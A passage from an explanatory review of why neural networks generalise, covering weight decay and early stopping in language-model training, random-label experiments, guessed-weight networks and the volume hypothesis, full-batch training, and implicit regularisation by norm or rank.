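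Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement. Stronger decay narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and helped a linear classifier identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal values. It also reduced the rank of some of the matrices in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Decay on two matrices that are multiplied together penalises the singular values of their product, much as an L2 penalty on two ReLU layers becomes an L1 penalty on the output weights. The experiments do not show which of these changes causes the improvement.

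Weight decay may not help when an already trained model is trained further. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text improved the model, but adding weight decay did not. This is probably because decay pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from what the model has already learned, whereas early stopping keeps them close to their starting values.

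### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these experiments used between 100 million and a few billion tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues mention a published model similar in size to theirs that was trained on 36 trillion. Kim and colleagues fitted trends to four text budgets and predict that regularisation will still help with more text, but their largest budget was 1.6 billion tokens. Their strongest results are in validation loss. On three benchmarks, their tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 per cent and the 600-million-parameter one 60.0, each with a standard error of about 0.7.

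Few experiments directly compare stopping within a run with weight decay. The main comparisons, by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, are between weak and strong decay, with the number of epochs tuned for each. They show that decay adds much to early stopping, but not how well decay would work without it. Gao and colleagues tracked validation loss over 120 epochs at three strengths of decay, but they kept the step size constant, so every checkpoint still contained noise.

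A more direct test would train models with several strengths of weight decay on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and branch each run into the learning-rate decay phase at several points, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs. The branches would show how the best stopping time changes as weight decay increases, and whether strong enough weight decay makes early stopping unnecessary. Each strength of weight decay would also need its own learning rate.

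## Does generalisation come from the training procedure?

Networks large enough to memorise their training data often generalise well, and many researchers credit the training procedure for this. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) summarises their reasoning. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Large networks can fit random labels, so their size does not stop them from overfitting.
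2. Most weight settings that fit the training data would generalise badly.
3. Networks trained without explicit regularisation generalise well anyway.
4. Training must therefore select good solutions from among those that fit.

The evidence that networks can fit random labels is solid. The evidence that they generalise without explicit regularisation is also solid, with some qualification. Researchers mainly disagree about whether most weight settings that fit the training data generalise poorly.

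### What random labels rule out

The image network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels generalised well when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the true ones, reaching 85.75 per cent test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. The network, the optimiser and its settings were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

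The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A network fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels without weight decay and 87.8 per cent with it. On CIFAR-10, networks also fitted images made of pure random noise. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels.

Stochastic gradient descent can reach solutions that memorise the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that training did so when the labels were random, so an inability to reach these solutions can't explain why networks generalise. If training selects good solutions, it must do so by preferring them when the data contain a real pattern.

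### How well networks do without explicit regularisation

Zhang and colleagues also switched the usual regularisers on and off. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Augmentation and weight decay | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
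| Three fully connected hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | not reported | not reported | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.8 (with dropout) | 73.0 | 67.2 | 59.8 |

On CIFAR-10, weight decay never changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points, though the benefit depends on the set-up and was larger in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' residual network. On ImageNet, removing every regulariser lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 59.8 per cent. That is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, but training accuracy was 99.5 per cent, so the network was overfitting badly by any ordinary standard. These results suggest that the networks generalise without explicit regularisation, but that regularisation can still matter a good deal.

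The ImageNet runs also allow a rough comparison of early stopping with weight decay. Without augmentation, the best test accuracy during training was 63.2 per cent with no weight decay and 72.6 per cent with it.

| ImageNet, no augmentation | End of training | Best point in training |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| Weight decay | 67.2 | 72.6 |

Early stopping alone gained 3.4 points, weight decay alone 7.4, and the two together 12.8, so neither made the other redundant. The early-stopping figures are upper limits, because Zhang and colleagues used the test set to choose the best stopping point. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential gain from early stopping.

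### Guessing weights until they fit

Some networks fit their training data but generalise badly. LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, can classify a few training digits perfectly while getting all 10,000 test digits wrong. But the argument that generalisation comes from the training procedure holds only if such solutions are typical. The direct way to check is to draw weights at random, keep only the networks that fit the training data, and test those.

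Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used a method they call Guess and Check. They drew each LeNet weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept drawing new networks until one correctly classified all of its 2 to 32 training examples, which came from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had to be tiny because random guessing gets 32 two-class labels right only about once in four billion tries.

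Networks with guessed weights reportedly generalised about as well as trained ones, and wider networks did better. These results led to the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. If the hypothesis is true, almost any method that fits the data will find a solution that generalises well, and gradient descent explains little of why networks generalise.

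However, Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only when both had a similar training loss after rescaling the weights. In their slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that without grouping networks by loss, stochastic gradient descent "would perform much much better", because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Drawing the starting weights between −1 and 1 makes them unusually large, so the loss is already close to zero once every training example is classified correctly. The gradients then vanish and training effectively stops. Guessing is unaffected, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant does not change which class the network picks. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the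 digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks per method.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from large starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

With standard starting weights, trained networks made less than a quarter as many errors as guessed ones. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted every training example, and test accuracy improved in almost all cases. So gradient descent selects among the solutions that fit.

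The typical network that fit the 16 training examples reached 82.8 per cent accuracy, which is mediocre but far better than the 50 per cent or so expected by chance. The premise that most fitting weight settings generalise badly is too strong for this task, and so is the volume hypothesis in its original form.

Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but guessed networks performed about the same at any width. Width also didn't change the chance that a random network fitted the data, so the benefit of extra width in these experiments came from gradient descent. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and did not affect trained ones. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

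### Why guessing should improve with more data

All of these training sets had at most 32 examples, and there is a simple reason to expect guessing to do better with more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the reasoning to two papers from 2024. Suppose that a share $p$ of all weight settings computes the true function. If no label is wrong, all of these settings fit the training data. A network with an error rate above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most

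$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}.$$

On average, then, networks that fit the data but have an error above $\epsilon$ make up at most a share $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of the weight space. This is much smaller than $p$ once $\epsilon$ is somewhat above

$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{n}.$$

The argument still works if the true function is extremely rare. If one weight setting in $10^{100}$ computes it, then with 10,000 examples almost every network that fits them has an error below 2.5 per cent. With 16 examples, the formula gives an error bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

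Everything then depends on $p$. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, worked out a lower limit for networks with continuous weights, in the case where a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data. A network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can contain the small one, using only $w$ units in each layer. The weights into those units must be close to particular values, and there are about $wW$ of them per layer. All the other weights can be anything, because the units they feed have no effect on the output. The number of weights that matter is therefore about $wWD$ instead of the full $W^2D$. After allowing for small deviations that can build up from layer to layer, Madhow and Wang prove that a random fitting network has an error of order

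$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. (They treat regression, and count a prediction as an error if it misses by more than a set tolerance.) For a small network with width 10 and depth 3 inside one with width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

The theorem shows that, at least in principle, generalisation does not require a clever optimiser. It explains two of the main facts about real networks less well. The bound gets worse as the network widens, whereas trained networks usually get better. Madhow and Wang also extend the result to wrong labels, but if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order $W\epsilon$. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is already uninformative when one label in a thousand is wrong, and real networks tolerate far more than that.

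Pakman and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size. Randomly guessed weights would almost never fit hundreds of examples in ten classes, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting very rare states. It takes a random walk through weight settings and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is more likely to accept a move to a rare combination than to a common one, so the walk visits all combinations about equally often. The corrections needed to even out the visits give the counts. The researchers applied the method to three convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each weight either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing.

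The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of another group, which used larger training sets and estimated that typical networks that fit the training data generalised as well as trained ones or better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that the volume hypothesis can fail when data are scarce. But a training set of 600 images is still small, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

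*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of the region in weight space around a trained network where its behaviour stays nearly the same. Networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than those that had not. The volume hypothesis predicts this, but the size of one region does not determine the total volume of such regions, because there may be many small ones.

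### A case where guessing provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the same question in matrix factorisation, where they could prove results. The task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ from fewer measurements than it has entries, each measurement being a weighted sum of the entries. This is only possible because $W^*$ has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. The model is a product of matrices,

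$$W = W_d\,W_{d-1}\cdots W_1,$$

which is a linear network of depth $d$, and its width $k$ is the inner dimension of the product. (They also allow some nonlinear functions between the matrices.) The width is large enough for the product to have any rank.

Guessing provably gets worse as the network widens, until a guess that fits the measurements is no better on the rest of the matrix than one that ignores them. The reason is easiest to see with two matrices, where each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $k$ random products and $k$ is the network's width. When $k$ is large, the entries behave like independent normal variables, and measuring some combinations of such variables gives no information about the combinations perpendicular to them. With normally distributed weights, the advantage of a guess that fits the measurements over one that ignores them shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

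Gradient descent avoids this problem. An earlier theorem shows that with two layers, suitable measurements and very small starting weights, gradient descent recovers the matrix with high probability at any width. This is the first case where anyone has proved that guessing is worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so after rescaling it is almost rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, a deep guess that fits the measurements is nearly always close to it, and the probability of failure falls like $1/d$. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted. Gradient descent recovered the matrix well in nearly all settings.

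Peleg and Hein found that depth made guessing worse, so depth evidently doesn't always help. Its benefit depends on how well a product of many random matrices matches a rank-one target. The width result is also limited, because it assumes a symmetry that rules out ReLU units and keeps the required closeness of fit constant as the width grows. It doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang, because their bound gives no useful guarantee when the network is very wide relative to the number of examples.

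### Training without randomness

If training does select good solutions, the noise in stochastic gradient descent is an obvious possible cause. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by removing the noise. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, computing every gradient on all 50,000 images, and changed the procedure until the results matched those of a well-tuned run with mini-batches.

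| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer run and slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

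Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length (here 0.25), which limits how far the weights can move in one step and keeps training stable. The penalty stands in for the noise. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into $K$ fixed blocks $B_j$ and minimised

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert\nabla L_{B_j}(w)\rVert^2,$$

along with the usual weight decay. The average squared gradient of the blocks equals the squared gradient of the whole loss plus the spread of the block gradients around it. The penalty is therefore Barrett and Dherin's penalty for finite steps, plus a term that discourages solutions on which different parts of the dataset pull the weights in different directions. Adding the same penalty to mini-batch training raised accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, as one would expect if mini-batches already have this effect.

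Longer and more stable training closed more than 18 points of the original 20-point gap and brought the full-batch run to about the same training loss as the mini-batch run. The regularisation penalty closed the last 1.8 points.

Random augmentation still added some noise to these runs, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on a fixed dataset containing ten altered copies of each image. Full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy on this dataset, against 95.20 for mini-batch training. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, against 90.07 for mini-batch training with retuned settings.

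Noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. Neyshabur and colleagues' runs with conjugate gradient had already suggested this for small networks. But full-batch training still uses gradient descent from small starting weights, and these experiments also used two explicit penalties. The experiments rule out noise as the explanation of how training selects solutions here, and leave open whether gradient descent itself is responsible.

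### Small norms and low rank

In linear regression, gradient descent is known to select the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Matrix factorisation is the standard test of whether it also minimises some norm, or measure of size, in deeper networks. Some entries of a matrix are known, and the model $W = W_2W_1$ is used to fill in the rest. Weight decay on both factors is equivalent to a penalty on the trace norm of $W$, the sum of its singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that even without this penalty, gradient descent with small steps and starting weights close to zero finds the solution with the smallest trace norm. Other researchers proved this in special cases. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm describes which solution gradient descent selects.

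Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the matter with a 2-by-2 matrix in which three entries are known:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace norm is $\sqrt{x^2+4}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. Every other norm also grows without limit as $x$ does. But as $x$ grows, the matrix gets closer to having rank one, both relative to its size and in absolute terms. Its two singular values are both 1 at $x = 0$, about 10.1 and 0.1 at $x = 10$, and about 100 and 0.01 at $x = 100$.

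Gradient flow pushes $x$ towards infinity in at least half of all random starts. The reason is that the determinant of $W$ never changes sign during training, given starting matrices that are balanced in size. It is positive in half of the starts, and then

$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}$$

throughout. Training brings the right-hand side towards 1 and $W_{22}$ towards 0, so $W_{11}$ has to grow without limit. When the three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, $W_{11}$ is already above 98. Every norm is then far from its minimum, while the matrix is close to rank one.

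Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent minimises rank rather than norm, and found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorisations, which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. Their example is extreme in that no exact solution has rank one and the norm diverges only as the loss approaches zero. It shows that norm minimisation is not a general law, but in many problems the smallest-norm and lowest-rank solutions are the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later constructed nonlinear networks for which no fixed function of the weights describes which solution training selects, which extends the doubt beyond norms and linear networks.

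A smaller norm doesn't guarantee better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which selects the solution of smallest norm. A standard preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 on raw pixels to 390, but cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection to explanations based on implicit regularisation. These explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to generalisation. Classical theory proves that a method generalises if it chooses from a class of functions with low capacity, whatever the individual functions look like. The results on matrices and random networks fit the objection, because their guarantees rest on assumptions about the data. Gradient descent recovers a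 matrix because the true matrix has low rank, and random networks generalise because a small network can explain the data.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that generalisation comes from the training procedure may mean that the procedure affects generalisation, is sufficient for it, or is equivalent to some penalty. The evidence for these three interpretations differs greatly.

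It is well established that the training procedure affects generalisation. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing the size of the starting weights raised test accuracy from 83.6 to 96.3 per cent, with the same architecture, the same 16 images and a perfect fit in both cases. Large initial step sizes can also lead to a different and better solution. Alexander and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds in a case where guessing can't.

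Whether the training procedure is sufficient for generalisation depends on other conditions, such as the data and the architecture. It isn't sufficient for all data, because the same procedure produced a network no better than chance on test data when the training labels were random. On clean CIFAR-10 labels with a suitable architecture, it was enough for 86 per cent test accuracy without weight decay, augmentation or early stopping. On ImageNet, it left a gap of 40 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Test accuracy can also fall well below its peak when networks are trained for a long time on noisy labels.

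The most demanding claim is that the training procedure is equivalent to adding a penalty. This holds exactly for early stopping in linear regression, where the penalty depends on the training inputs. Geiping and colleagues replaced the effect of mini-batch noise with a penalty and got the same accuracy, but two procedures can be equally accurate and still find different functions. Razin and Cohen's example shows that no norm can serve as the penalty in every case, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of penalty. Gradient matching can estimate the best-fitting penalty from a family, but that penalty is an explanation only if it also predicts the result on other datasets.

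A training procedure can have a large effect without being equivalent to any simple penalty, so Razin and Cohen's result is not evidence against implicit regularisation in general. The success of full-batch training with a penalty also does not show that ordinary networks generalise because of the penalty.

### The case for architecture and data

The alternative view is that generalisation depends mostly on architecture and data, and the training procedure only has to find a solution that fits. Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 without regularisation give this view some support. The convolutional Inception network reached a test accuracy of 85.8 per cent and the fully connected network 52.4 per cent, although both had about the same number of weights, used similar optimiser settings and fit the training data perfectly. This 33-point difference is about 20 times the largest effect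 of weight decay in the same experiments. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered Inception's test accuracy by 76 points.

These comparisons do not fully separate the effects of architecture and training, because all the networks were trained with gradient descent. An architecture may generalise better because good solutions fill more of its weight space, or because gradient descent works better on it. Peleg and Hein's results on width are an example of the second possibility, since wider networks generalised better only when trained with gradient descent. Geiping and colleagues also note that standard architectures and settings have been tuned for stochastic gradient descent for years, so an architecture may perform well partly because it suits the optimiser.

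Dataset size probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Many different functions fit a few dozen examples, so it matters a lot which one the training procedure finds. With more examples, most functions that generalise badly no longer fit, so the choice matters less. Pakman and colleagues' method could show how much of the advantage of convolutional networks remains without gradient descent, by comparing random networks with and without convolutions that all fit the training data. All three of their networks begin with a convolutional layer, so their experiments don't include this comparison.
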